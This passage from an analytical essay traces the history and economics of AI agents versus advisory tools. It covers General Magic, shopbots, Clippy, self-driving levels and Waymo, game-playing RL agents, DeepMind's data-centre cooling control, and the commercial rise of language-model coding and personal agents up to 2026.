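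Telescript attracted few customers. AT&T opened PersonaLink, a messaging network that used Telescript, in September 1994. The Los Angeles Times reported in *AT&T May Unplug PersonaLink Network* (April 1996) that it was still the only commercial online service using Telescript and had failed to attract much business. AT&T closed it that August, saying it was moving its services from proprietary networks to the Internet (AT&T, 1996). General Magic (1996) then reported quarterly revenue of $0.8 million, down from $3.2 million a year earlier, and a loss of $12.4 million. It cut its workforce from about 280 to 200, and its accumulated losses had reached $105 million.

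Weak demand ended the service, but customers never had a chance to buy the agents General Magic had promised. The available agents performed "customized messaging tasks" on one network. That network did not fully support communication with any other Telescript network that might open, and General Magic expected it would take another two years before other companies could use Telescript without a lot of help. Agents that could shop around would have been worth little with so few places to send them. Meanwhile, people could reach far more services on the web without an agent.

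General Magic later reissued the technology as Tabriz, agent software for websites and corporate networks, but closed in 2002. It failed mostly because of its technology and timing, but its failure also shows that investors will wait only so long for customers to arrive.

### BargainFinder and the shops that refused it

The shopping program BargainFinder had a different problem, which was that some of the online shops it checked for prices blocked it. Smith (2002), in *The Impact of Shopbots on Electronic Markets*, calls it the first Internet "shopbot" and traces it to a 1995 internal project at Andersen Consulting. Crowston and MacInnes, in *The Effects of Market-Enabling Internet Agents on Competition and Prices*, explain that a user entered the artist and title of a music CD, and the program collected its price from several shops.

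BargainFinder was a Tool AI for its user because it compared prices and left the purchase to a person. The shops objected to being compared on price alone rather than to autonomy itself, and some websites now resist AI agents in much the same way. BargainFinder's disappearance is poor evidence about demand, because the shops' refusal damaged it whether or not shoppers wanted it, and because it began as an experiment at a consultancy.

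Another of Maes's projects, Kasbah, avoided the problem by creating a market where everyone had agreed to deal with agents, so nobody had a reason to block them. A seller might tell an agent to ask $12 for a second-hand CD, accept no less than $9 and take up to two months. The agent then negotiated with buyers or their agents. By early 1997, Maes's group had tested Kasbah with 200 people and was preparing a trial across MIT.

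Commercial shopbots instead won retailers over by selling them better positions in the listings. At first, most shopbots listed products by price and earned commissions of 3% to 5% on sales. By early 2001, according to Smith, most let retailers pay for a higher position, and these payments provided about 40% of a typical shopbot's revenue. In 2000, the technology website CNET paid $700 million for one shopbot, MySimon. Investors were willing to pay for software that helped people shop, but paid placement had made that software serve shoppers' interests less.

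Smith's evidence about customers also suggests why these programs did not go on to buy things by themselves. In nearly 40,000 searches for books on one comparison site, only 49% of customers chose the lowest price, so an agent that always bought the cheapest copy would have chosen wrongly for about half of them. Customers would pay $1.72 more to buy from Amazon than from an unknown shop, and $2.50 more to return to a shop they had chosen before. People buying computer memory cared far more about price, and some sellers exploited this by advertising cheap parts with high failure rates. A person who followed the link could read the warning on the seller's page, but a simple buying agent would have ordered the part anyway.

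### The Office Assistant

Microsoft could try an assistant on the public without outside investors by including it in software that people already bought. The Office Assistant, whose best-known character was a paperclip called Clippy, arrived with Office 97. It grew out of a research project called Lumière. *The Lumiere Project*, a 1998 paper by Microsoft researchers, describes a prototype for Excel that tracked what users did and estimated what help they needed. If someone searched through several menus, selected the whole spreadsheet and paused, the program might infer that the person was stuck.

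The prototype also estimated the probability that the user would welcome help at that moment, and offered help only when this probability passed a threshold the user could adjust. If the user ignored the offer, the window disappeared after a short apology. The threshold resembled the tell-me threshold in Maes's agents, though Lumière only gave advice.

The version Microsoft sold left out the threshold, kept no record of each user's skill, and considered only the most recent actions. The researchers' probability model supplied answers only when somebody asked for help, while a simpler set of rules determined when Clippy should interrupt. Clippy therefore kept offering beginners' tips to people who did not need them.

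Microsoft turned Clippy off by default in Office XP, saying the new version was so easy to use that Clippy was no longer necessary (Microsoft, 2001). The company had an interest in saying this because it was selling the upgrade. Luke Swartz, a Stanford student, interviewed users for a thesis on why people hated the paperclip. He called it "almost a textbook case" of how not to design such an agent, according to The Harvard Crimson's *What Not to Do With a Paper Clip*. Microsoft removed Clippy completely in Office 2007.

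Here demand does seem to have been the cause, since users disliked the tool's unwanted advice and Microsoft withdrew the product. But the same package included Word's AutoCorrect, a very narrow agent that changed misspelled words as people typed, without asking permission, and this feature has survived to this day. It acts often, is usually right, and lets a user reverse a bad correction with a keystroke.

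### Six levels of driving automation

Driving allows a closer comparison because car makers and taxi companies sell the same task with different amounts of human involvement. The engineering association SAE International divides driving automation into six levels.

| Level | What the system does | Who is responsible for the driving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brakes briefly in an emergency | The driver |
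| 1 | Steers or controls speed | The driver |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | The driver, who must watch the road throughout |
| 3 | Drives by itself in certain conditions | The system, until it asks the person to take over |
| 4 | Drives by itself in certain conditions, and stops safely if it cannot continue | The system |
| 5 | Drives by itself wherever a person could | The system |

The levels describe who has to drive, while courts and legislators decide who pays after a crash. The biggest change for the driver comes between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 car may handle a whole motorway journey without a mistake, but its driver must keep watching the road. At Level 3 the driver can read or watch a film, but must respond when the car signals them to take over. At Level 4 nobody needs to be in the driving seat.

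A Level 2 system turns the wheel without waiting for approval, and the driver can only correct it, so it isn't Tool AI even though car makers market it as "driver assistance." The Tool AI in this market is navigation software, which gives the driver advice. People who buy Level 2 are paying for a machine that acts under constant supervision, and their purchases are not evidence that they prefer advice.

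### From desert races to robotaxis

In 2004, DARPA held the first of its Grand Challenge races, offering $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle finished a 142-mile course in the Mojave Desert fastest. The best vehicle covered less than eight miles. In 2005, five vehicles completed a similar course, and a team from Stanford University won $2 million. A team from Carnegie Mellon University won another $2 million in 2007, when the vehicles had to drive in traffic on the streets of a disused air base.

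Google started its driverless car project in 2009 and hired leading members of both winning teams. It had spent about $1.1 billion on the project by the end of 2015, a court case later revealed, without selling any rides. The project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. Waymo first took money from outside its parent company, Alphabet, in March 2020, when it raised $2.25 billion. Around that time it was giving one or two thousand rides a week, most of them with a human safety driver in the car.

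Car makers invested on a similar scale. General Motors (GM) bought the start-up Cruise in 2016 and spent more than $10 billion on it over the next eight years. Ford promised $1 billion to another start-up, Argo AI, in 2017, and Volkswagen later contributed money and a research unit together worth $2.6 billion. These sums refute the third premise as it stands. But investors expected a huge market for rides, so they were betting on future demand. Much of the money also came from companies that made large profits from advertising or ordinary cars and could wait longer than General Magic's shareholders.

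Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, their driverless-car company, in October 2022, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Ford's management said that profitable driverless cars on a large scale were still a long way off, and moved its spending toward Level 2 and Level 3 systems for its own cars. Argo had hardly begun to sell rides, so it closed because the technology was taking longer than its owners were willing to fund, not because passengers had rejected it.

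Cruise's closure had more to do with safety and regulation. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended the company's permits and accused it of withholding information about the crash. GM ended the robotaxi programme in December 2024, citing the time and money it would need and growing competition. It moved the technical work to Super Cruise, its Level 2 system.

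By then, Super Cruise was available on more than 20 GM models, and customers were driving over 10 million miles a month with it. Driver assistance had spread while robotaxi companies were still testing, because car makers could sell it as an option on cars people were buying anyway. It also earned money long before it could drive without supervision.

Sales of one such product, Tesla's "Full Self-Driving", are harder to interpret. Tesla has charged extra for it since 2016, and the price reached $15,000 in the United States in 2022, although the driver still had to supervise the system. Some buyers wanted the assistance it already offered, while others, like investors, were paying in advance for autonomy that Tesla had promised.

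### Why Level 3 has sold poorly

Level 3 has not done better than Level 2, as it should have if buyers wanted more autonomy at each step. Honda leased only 100 Level 3 cars in Japan from 2021. Mercedes began selling its Drive Pilot system in Germany in 2022 and later offered it in California and Nevada. It left the system out of the revised S-Class it introduced in January 2026 because it had found too little demand to justify the cost. Stellantis shelved its Level 3 system in 2025. China, however, approved two Level 3 models for limited use in December 2025.

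One reason for the poor sales is that the product did very little. In the United States, Drive Pilot worked only on certain freeways, in daylight and clear weather, at up to 40 miles an hour and behind another car. It cost $2,500 a year. For an owner who drives an hour a day, spends a quarter of that time in suitable traffic jams, and values the freedom to look away at $10 an hour, the system is worth about $900 a year. Such a buyer could want autonomy and still reasonably decide against Drive Pilot.

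Car makers also have a reason to avoid Level 3. Mercedes said it would take responsibility for crashes that Drive Pilot caused while working as intended. In Germany the car's keeper and their insurer still have to compensate the victim, but they can try to recover the money from the maker. At Level 2, the driver usually takes the blame for failing to intervene. A car maker can therefore sell much of the same technology at Level 2 and leave the supervision and most of the risk to the customer.

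### Why a taxi company gains more

In the earlier calculation, a firm keeps a human reviewer when the errors that person catches would cost more than the reviewing. The owner of a private car supervises the car's driving without pay, so removing this work saves no wages. The owner is also travelling anyway and may not mind driving.

A taxi company has to pay the driver who supervises the car. If a taxi works 14 hours a day for 350 days a year and its drivers cost $20 an hour, removing them saves $98,000 a year. Sensors and computers costing $50,000 would then pay for themselves in about six months, or in about a year if half of the saving goes on cleaning, depots and remote staff. A private owner who drives an hour a day and values that hour at $10 would need almost 14 years to recover the same cost, assuming the car could handle every trip.

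The company can also limit itself to areas where its cars work well, while a private owner may want to drive to another state. It still needs some remote staff to give guidance when a car's software can't interpret a situation, but in early 2026 Waymo had only about 70 of them on duty at a time for some 3,000 cars. At more than 40 cars per employee, labour costs were far below those of an ordinary taxi company.

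This explains why the first buyers of the most autonomous cars have been in the taxi business. If buyers preferred advice to autonomy, we would expect Level 3 cars to outsell Level 4 cars, because they leave more control with the driver.

### Waymo in late 2026

Waymo now has many customers. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reported in November that Waymo's cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. At an average fare of $20, that would be about $520 million a year. Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026 alone, roughly 30 years of fares at that rate, so its investors are still paying mainly for expected growth. The rides show that people will pay to travel without a driver, but they don't yet show that fares can repay what the technology cost.

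The safety record is better established. Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have had. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's figure of 841 fewer such crashes, which implies about 185, compared with roughly 1,026 for human drivers.

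The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent body funded by American insurers, found a smaller but still large difference. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports the institute's figures as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. The advantage varied widely by city, so a good average doesn't guarantee the same benefit in a new one. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco.

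Regulators were not satisfied either. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, but the state called the cars an "imminent hazard." The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but kept serving city streets.

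Passengers still wanted freeway rides, so the pause is not evidence of weak demand. The pause shows that Waymo's cars, which run the same software, can repeat a mistake across the fleet, a risk that a low crash rate can hide. When one human driver misreads a construction site, other drivers usually don't repeat the error. Investors who fund autonomy before customers pay for it therefore have to allow for the chance that a single fault will take much of the service off the road at once.

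## Does research follow sales? Game-playing agents and the turn to language models

Waymo's investors were paying for a service that the public might one day buy. The game-playing agents of the 2010s are harder to reconcile with the fourth premise, that research follows sales. The AI labs DeepMind and OpenAI spent years on these systems, which acted thousands of times in a row without approval and had almost no customers. OpenAI then turned to language models, which found customers, so its history also helps to show whether sales draw research away from agents.

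### How OpenAI Five learned to play

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes one of these agents in detail. OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. It acted 7.5 times a second, or about 20,000 times in a 45-minute game, compared with about 80 moves in a typical chess game. Each time, a neural network received about 16,000 values describing the visible part of the map and chose among at least 8,000 possible actions.

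The agent began by playing at random and improved by repeating four steps:

1. Copies of the agent play each other. In 80% of games both teams use the latest version, and in the rest the latest version plays an older one.
2. The system scores the results. It rewards winning, but also smaller gains such as collecting gold, and subtracts whatever the other team earned.
3. It compares these rewards with what the network had predicted. An action that led to more reward than predicted has a positive "advantage."
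4. It makes actions with a positive advantage more likely in similar situations, and the others less likely. The learning algorithm limits the size of each change. With a limit of 20%, for example, an action that the network chose 10% of the time gains nothing more from the update once its probability passes 12%.

The smaller rewards were important for training, since a single win or loss gives little indication of which of 20,000 decisions mattered. The agent also had to learn to wait for its rewards. The system multiplied a reward by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for each decision that came before it. Berner and colleagues define the agent's horizon as

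*H* = *T*/(1 − γ),

where *T* is the 0.133 seconds between decisions. When γ is 0.9993, the horizon is about three minutes, and a reward that far ahead counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Raising the horizon to between 6 and 12 minutes made an already skilled agent win more often.

In April 2019, after ten months of training, OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, although Berner and colleagues count as wins 3,140 games that the human players abandoned. By the five grading questions, it was highly autonomous in most respects: nobody approved its moves, it played whole games between checks, and it had learned from outcomes. But its goal was only to win one game, and a mistake did no lasting harm because the players could start again.

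### Why games suited the method

Games provided a clear score and an almost unlimited supply of practice. Every two seconds, OpenAI Five learned from about two million frames, or more than 18 hours of play at the game's normal speed. The practice also had to be recent. In small experiments, training on games only a few minutes old slowed learning significantly because the agent had already changed. Berner and colleagues suggest that their method could solve any contest between two teams if a computer can simulate hundreds of thousands of copies of it. Businesses such as YouTube, which have to learn from real customers, rarely have this option.

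The skill was also hard to use anywhere else. OpenAI Five could play only 17 of the game's 117 characters and relied on hand-written rules to choose its purchases. More than twenty times in ten months, the team had to adapt the network to changes in the game's rules or the agent's design so that it kept what it had learned, once just eight days before the match with the champions. A company with a different problem would have had to build its own simulator and pay for its own training.

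DeepMind, in London, had chosen games for similar reasons. In 2013 its researchers combined a neural network with an older RL method to produce DQN, which learned to play Atari video games from screen images. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and its AlphaStar reached professional level at the strategy game StarCraft II while OpenAI was still training its Dota agent.

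### Who paid for the games

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. The encyclopedia article *Google DeepMind* gives reported prices from $400 million to $650 million and says Facebook had also negotiated with the company. Its early investors included Jaan Tallinn, who had warned Karnofsky how easily a tool could become an agent. DeepMind was then much better known for its Atari research than for any product, so Google was paying mainly for researchers and what they might achieve.

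DeepMind's accounts show how long Google kept funding it. The figures for 2017 and 2018 come from Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million*, those for 2019 from Bloomberg's *Google’s DeepMind AI Research Costs Stretch Into the Billions* (2020), and those for 2020 from Hellard's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit*. The later figures come from DeepMind's own filings.

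| Year | Turnover (£ million) | Profit or loss (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 54 | −302 |
| 2018 | 103 | −470 |
| 2019 | 266 | −477 |
| 2020 | 826 | 44 |
| 2021 | 1,365 | 102 |
| 2022 | 1,081 | 61 |
| 2023 | 1,527 | 113 |
| 2024 | 1,325 | 174 |

DeepMind lost about £1.25 billion in the first three of these years, and in 2019 a Google subsidiary wrote off a £1.1 billion loan to it. The profits that followed came from work for other companies in the group rather than for outside customers. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2023) describes all of the turnover for 2021 and 2022 as payment from those companies for research and development, and the *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 does the same for the following two years. A source quoted by Hellard called such internal prices potentially "entirely arbitrary." From 2021 to 2024, turnover exceeded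 administration expenses by 7% to 19%, as one would expect if Google covered the laboratory's costs and added a margin.

Some of this money paid for useful work. A DeepMind spokesperson told City A.M., in *Google-owned AI firm Deepmind suffers ballooning losses as debt mounts*, that a team applying its research to Google's own problems had nearly doubled its revenue in 2018. But that revenue was less than a quarter of the company's costs, so it can't explain why Google funded the rest. Google may have wanted the prestige of beating a Go champion, which helps attract researchers, or may have expected general AI to be worth a great deal later. Google could sensibly have spent the money for either reason without any customer choosing an agent over a tool.

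OpenAI began as a non-profit in December 2015. Fortune (2015) quoted its aim of doing research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return," with $1 billion in promised support. The non-profit received much less. OpenAI later said it had raised less than $45 million from Elon Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. In 2018 it hoped to raise $100 million and got just under $50 million, according to *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017*, a report from the trial of Musk's lawsuit against the company. One of that year's main donors was Gabe Newell, the head of Valve, which makes Dota 2. Newell was the donor closest to being a customer, but he gave the money as a donation.

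Research on game agents therefore did not follow sales at either laboratory, so the fourth premise is false for this period. But the funding available from donors and a rich parent company was limited, and OpenAI reached its limit first.

### Cooling Google's data centres

One DeepMind project did have a customer with a practical problem. Jim Gao, an engineer who helped run Google's data centres, had been experimenting with machine learning since about 2013. He recalls in Sequoia Capital's *Phaidra’s Jim Gao on Building the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning* that he watched AlphaGo play in 2016 and then emailed DeepMind. He argued that running a data centre was also a game, with a score to improve, controls to adjust and limits to respect. Google already wanted to spend less on electricity, and the research on games suggested a new way to do it.

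The first system only gave advice. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes how DeepMind trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors to predict how efficiently the building would use energy. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the system could reject settings likely to break the operating limits. In tests on a live data centre, following the system's recommendations cut the energy used for cooling by 40%. According to DeepMind, this reduced the site's overhead, meaning all the energy that did not go to the computers, by 15%. If the computers use 100 units of electricity and the overhead is 12, a 15% cut saves 1.8 units.

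Operators had to read each recommendation and change the settings themselves, and at first they distrusted some of the advice. Gao remembers sitting with operators at a data centre in Iowa and thinking that the system had "learned the wrong thing." They tried its suggestion anyway, and energy use fell sharply. If they had trusted their own judgement, they would have rejected a good proposal, as R1's reviewers sometimes did.

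The operators later asked for the approval step to be removed. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that they found the recommendations too much work to carry out by hand and wanted the same savings without that work. Gao says they were tired of checking their email every 15 minutes. That is 96 times a day, so if each change took five minutes, the changes would take eight hours of work a day. The main problem was that the operators had other work to do. Delay, the main problem in trading, mattered less here because the building's temperature changes slowly.

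By August 2018 the system controlled the cooling directly in several data centres. Every five minutes it read the sensors, predicted the effects of many possible combinations of settings, and chose the one that would use the least energy within the safety limits. Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards, which work at different stages:

- Before acting, the system estimates how uncertain it is and discards actions in which it has low confidence. It checks the rest against limits that the operators have set, and the data centre's own control system checks them again.
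- While it runs, software monitors it continuously and keeps the remote AI in constant communication with the equipment.
- If it breaks a safety limit, control passes automatically to a neutral state. The older hand-written rules are ready to take over, and the change is gradual enough to avoid a sudden shock to the equipment.
- Operators can override it or switch it off at any time.

Google thus replaced approval of each action with enforced limits of the kind Knight Capital had lacked. The safeguards also reduced the loss from each error, because the equipment would reject many bad settings and soon correct others.

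The autonomous system improved cooling efficiency by about 12% at first and by about 30% nine months later. This seems worse than the advisory system's 40%, but the figures use different measures and cover different data centres. Google had also restricted the autonomous system to a narrower range of settings, accepting smaller savings for greater safety, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. The improvement over the nine months came as the training data grew from roughly 12 million examples to over 80 million, so it doesn't show how much the system gained from acting autonomously.

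This is one of the clearest tests of the first two premises, because the task and the customer stayed the same while the approval step disappeared. It supports both Karnofsky's prediction about trust and Gwern's view that buyers want outcomes. But the account comes from the companies that made the system, and Gao now runs Phaidra, which sells autonomous control to other industrial sites. It also conflicts with Data Centre Magazine (2026), which reports that Google's operators still review and carry out recommendations, with more automation to come. The magazine may be describing the 2016 system, or sites that never adopted the later one.

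DeepMind and Google later tried a similar approach outside the company, working with the equipment maker Trane on a university campus and in a building with shops, flats and a clinic (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*). Their system considered 100,000 possible actions at a time, discarded those likely to make the building uncomfortable or unsafe, and usually chose the best of the rest. They compared it with Trane's ordinary controls, for example by alternating the two from day to day, and found that it used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the other site.

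A month of operation produced only about 10,000 training examples, while OpenAI Five processed millions in a few seconds. This shortage is a major reason game methods spread slowly in industry, regardless of customer demand. Rawat regards the two buildings as field experiments rather than a lasting, widespread product. He also does not count Google's own data-centre system as confirmed RL, but Luo and colleagues say their RL algorithm is similar to the one Google used. The disagreement matters for the history of RL, but Google had removed the approval step whichever method it used.

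Buyers of cooling software can now choose between systems that run the cooling themselves and systems that advise staff. Phaidra's *Maximize resilience and token throughput across your AI factory infrastructure* lists a 2026 project for autonomous liquid cooling and a separate product that gives data-centre staff "AI-driven insights."

### OpenAI's turn to language models

In 2016, OpenAI tried to take RL beyond games by releasing Universe, software that let an agent operate games and websites through a screen, keyboard and mouse. Andrej Karpathy, who worked on an agent for web pages, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that the project was "way too early." An agent that clicked at random almost never completed a task, so it had almost no rewards to learn from. Karpathy now considers the focus on games a "misstep," because a useful agent first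 needed the knowledge that a language model acquires from text.

If a task on a website requires ten correct clicks in a row, with 20 possible clicks each time, an agent that clicks at random succeeds about once in ten trillion attempts. An agent that understands the page well enough to be right half the time succeeds about once in a thousand attempts, which is often enough to start learning.

OpenAI released its first GPT language model in June 2018, the month it began the main training run for OpenAI Five. It announced GPT-2 in February 2019, two months before the Dota match, and GPT-3 in May 2020. These models learned to predict the next word in large amounts of text, and OpenAI did not start selling access to them until June 2020. OpenAI (2020) called this service its first commercial product.

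Revenue is one possible explanation for the change of direction. OpenAI (2024) says it realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars for computing. It had nothing to sell at the time. In 2019 it created a for-profit company and raised $1 billion from Microsoft. The first reason OpenAI (2020) gave for releasing a commercial product was that it would help to ensure "enough funding to succeed." OpenAI also wanted to learn how people used the technology, and to be able to cut off anyone who misused it.

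Technical promise fits the dates better than commercial demand as the reason for the turn to language models. OpenAI worked on language models for two years before it charged for one. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Altman says the original plan was to publish research papers, with no product or business model in mind. OpenAI raised money in 2019, he says, because it had learned how performance improved with scale and needed to build larger models. Even then the commercial case was weak. Altman recalls that copywriting was the only real business customers could build on GPT-3, and that the service was doing "fine" but not great.

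Some of these statements are less reliable than others. The 2020 announcement dates from the time of the decision, while Altman was speaking in 2025. OpenAI published its timeline during a legal dispute with Musk over its change to a for-profit company, which gave it a reason to stress how much computing it needed. But the release dates don't depend on anyone's memory, and they rule out the simple explanation that OpenAI turned to language models because it saw customers buying them. Expected revenue probably had more influence on which models OpenAI made larger, since investors could more easily imagine a business in software that handles almost any text than in software that plays Dota.

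The first customers received a Tool AI, which took in text and returned text. OpenAI's rules partly shaped how they used it. The company reviewed each proposed application before release, treated open-ended uses as riskier, and listed keeping "a human in the loop" among the ways to make an application safer. Customers who kept an approval step may have wanted one, but OpenAI also favoured it.

Demand had a more visible influence on what came next. Altman says developers kept using OpenAI's test page to chat with the model, and the company took this as a sign of demand for a chatbot. It had thought of building one before 2020 but considered the models too weak. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It had trained the model partly with RL, so the method was still in use, although for a while OpenAI used it mainly to improve a system that gave advice.

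### Reinforcement learning returns

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a language model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It solved 74% of the problems on a difficult American school mathematics exam, while the earlier GPT-4o solved 12%. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar method in January 2025 along with its R1 model.

DeepSeek's method compares several attempts at the same problem. The model writes a group of answers, and a program gives each correct one a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. Training then makes the steps in an answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

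advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Karpathy ran into this difficulty with Universe, and it explains why RL needed to start from a capable language model, whose earlier training on text makes some of its first attempts succeed.

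The same approach can train a model to use software. The developer builds a practice environment, such as a copy of a shopping website, gives the model a task and checks at the end whether it has succeeded. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, controlled a browser by mouse and keyboard, using a model trained partly with RL. Universe agents had tried to do much the same eight years earlier.

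Laboratories now have to pay for realistic training environments and reliable scoring, which games had provided almost free. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments over the following year, several times the total that OpenAI's non-profit had raised in donations. In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI had said that it trained its Grok 4 model with RL on a scale comparable to the model's initial training on text. By then the laboratories had revenue from chatbots and programming assistants, and investors who expected agents to earn more.

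Sales probably delayed agents, though not necessarily by the full five years or so between OpenAI's last Dota match in 2019 and o1 in 2024. Altman describes the six months after ChatGPT's release as a scramble to build a company that could serve its users, and says he had wanted to run a research laboratory rather than a consumer business. The people and computers that kept the chatbot running were not available for research on agents.

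But if Karpathy is right that agents needed a language model to build on, the agents of 2019 could not have done office work however much funding they received. He is judging with hindsight, and his sense of timing is questionable. In October 2025 he told Patel that making agents work like employees would take about a decade. *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn't written a line of code in months* (Ma, 2026) reports that by March 2026 he had stopped writing code himself and was struggling to work out what was now possible. He had underestimated how quickly agents would improve once they had a language model, which if anything strengthens his point that they needed one.

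The first GPT models came before any customers, so sales did not create that foundation, but sales and investors who expected more of them helped pay to enlarge it. This weakens the market claim even where the fourth premise holds, because a laboratory that improves its model's advice to satisfy customers also gets a model that understands web pages, writes programs and sometimes completes a task on the first attempt. RL needs such a model to train an agent.

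## Did demand or supply bring the AI agents of 2023 to 2026?

The fifth premise is that the other four will still hold as AI improves. Since 2023, language models have improved fast enough to test it. AI companies sold them first as chat assistants and then as agents, often to the same customers. If the premise were true, those customers would have kept approving what the models proposed, rather than dropping the approval step as the models became more reliable. Sales alone can't settle the question, because companies built agents before many people asked for them and then had strong reasons to promote them.

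### How a language model uses tools

A language model only produces text. To make an agent, programmers put the model inside an ordinary program, often called a harness, which treats some of that text as commands. Suppose a user asks a coding agent why a program is failing one of its tests. The work then goes in a loop:

1. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, such as reading a file, editing a file or running a command.
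2. The model writes either an answer or a request to use a tool, in a format the harness can recognise. In this case it might ask to run the failing test.
3. The harness checks the request against the user's settings. It may go ahead, ask the user first, or refuse.
4. The harness runs the command and adds the result, such as an error message, to the text it has already sent.
5. The model reads the longer text and chooses its next step. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer, or when the user or a preset limit stops it.

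The approval step is part of the third stage, outside the model, so the same model can work as a Tool AI or an Agent AI depending on the user's settings.

The loop also affects what the seller earns. Suppliers often charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. If each step adds 1,000 tokens and the model rereads everything each time, it processes about 1.3 million tokens over 50 steps, while a single answer might need only about 1,000. Suppliers charge much less for text the model has already processed, but a customer who switches from advice to agents still usually buys far more computing.

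### From chatbots to personal agents

The first commercial successes were tools. ChatGPT answered questions, and GitHub's Copilot, on general sale from June 2022, suggested lines of code that the programmer could accept or ignore.

In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the developer Toran Bruce Richards published AutoGPT, a free program that ran GPT-4 in a loop and let it divide a goal into tasks. It attracted enormous interest from programmers within weeks, but it often repeated itself or lost track of the goal. AutoGPT's popularity showed that people were curious about agents, but it was poor evidence of what they would pay for, because the program was free.

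Agents that could use a screen came next. Anthropic released a test version of its "computer use" feature in October 2024, and OpenAI released Operator in January 2025 to subscribers paying $200 a month. Operator handed control back to the user for sensitive steps such as entering a password. OpenAI moved Operator's abilities into ChatGPT that July and closed the standalone product soon afterwards.

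Coding agents found a market sooner. In March 2024, the start-up Cognition announced Devin, which it called an AI software engineer. Anthropic introduced Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI introduced its Codex agent in May. GitHub also added an "agent mode" to Copilot that year, so programmers who had been accepting suggestions one at a time could let it edit files and run commands.

Personal agents reached a mass audience in 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, for its more expensive subscriptions in September and on 2 December opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, sometimes without a specific request. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg as saying that Meta's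 competing agent, Muse, had more than 10 million account holders in the United States and Canada after a month and a half. The number of accounts doesn't measure how many people let an agent spend money or send messages without asking them.

### What customers pay for

The strongest evidence of demand comes from programming. *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) describes a market that barely existed two years earlier, in which two companies now take 70% of the spending. The $34 billion covers AI for coding generally, so some of it pays for suggestions that a programmer accepts one by one rather than for agents.

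Anthropic's revenue grew quickly in 2026, by its own figures. In February the company said that its annualized revenue was $14 billion, including more than $2.5 billion from Claude Code. Wheatley reported total revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter, which implies about $11.6 billion for the second (*Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*, 2026). By the end of October annualized revenue had reached about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes (*Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). TMTPost adds that it rose by $10 billion in October alone and that 11,900 customers were each paying more than $100,000 a year (*Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元*, 2026).

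Customers who spend that much are usually past the trial stage. But the total is an upper limit on what customers pay Anthropic for agents, because Anthropic also sells chat subscriptions and access to its models. A bank that uses a model to summarise documents for its staff, for example, is buying a tool rather than an agent.

Use of coding agents has grown along with the revenue. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with signs of a coding agent has more than doubled since late 2025. The average Claude Code user now spends 20 hours a week with the product.

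Mowery and Rosenberg would ask whether the demand curve moved, and why. Companies had always wanted cheaper software, and programmers' wages did not jump in 2025. Demand shifted because the agents became good enough to buy, so the growth came mainly from the supply side, even though customers really did pay for them. In that respect the agents so far resemble the early memory chips that Kim and Lee studied.

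### How much work businesses hand over

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its Claude models, sorts conversations into two main groups. In "automation," the user hands the model a task and then does little else. In "augmentation," the user works on the task with the model, for example by revising a draft or asking for explanations.

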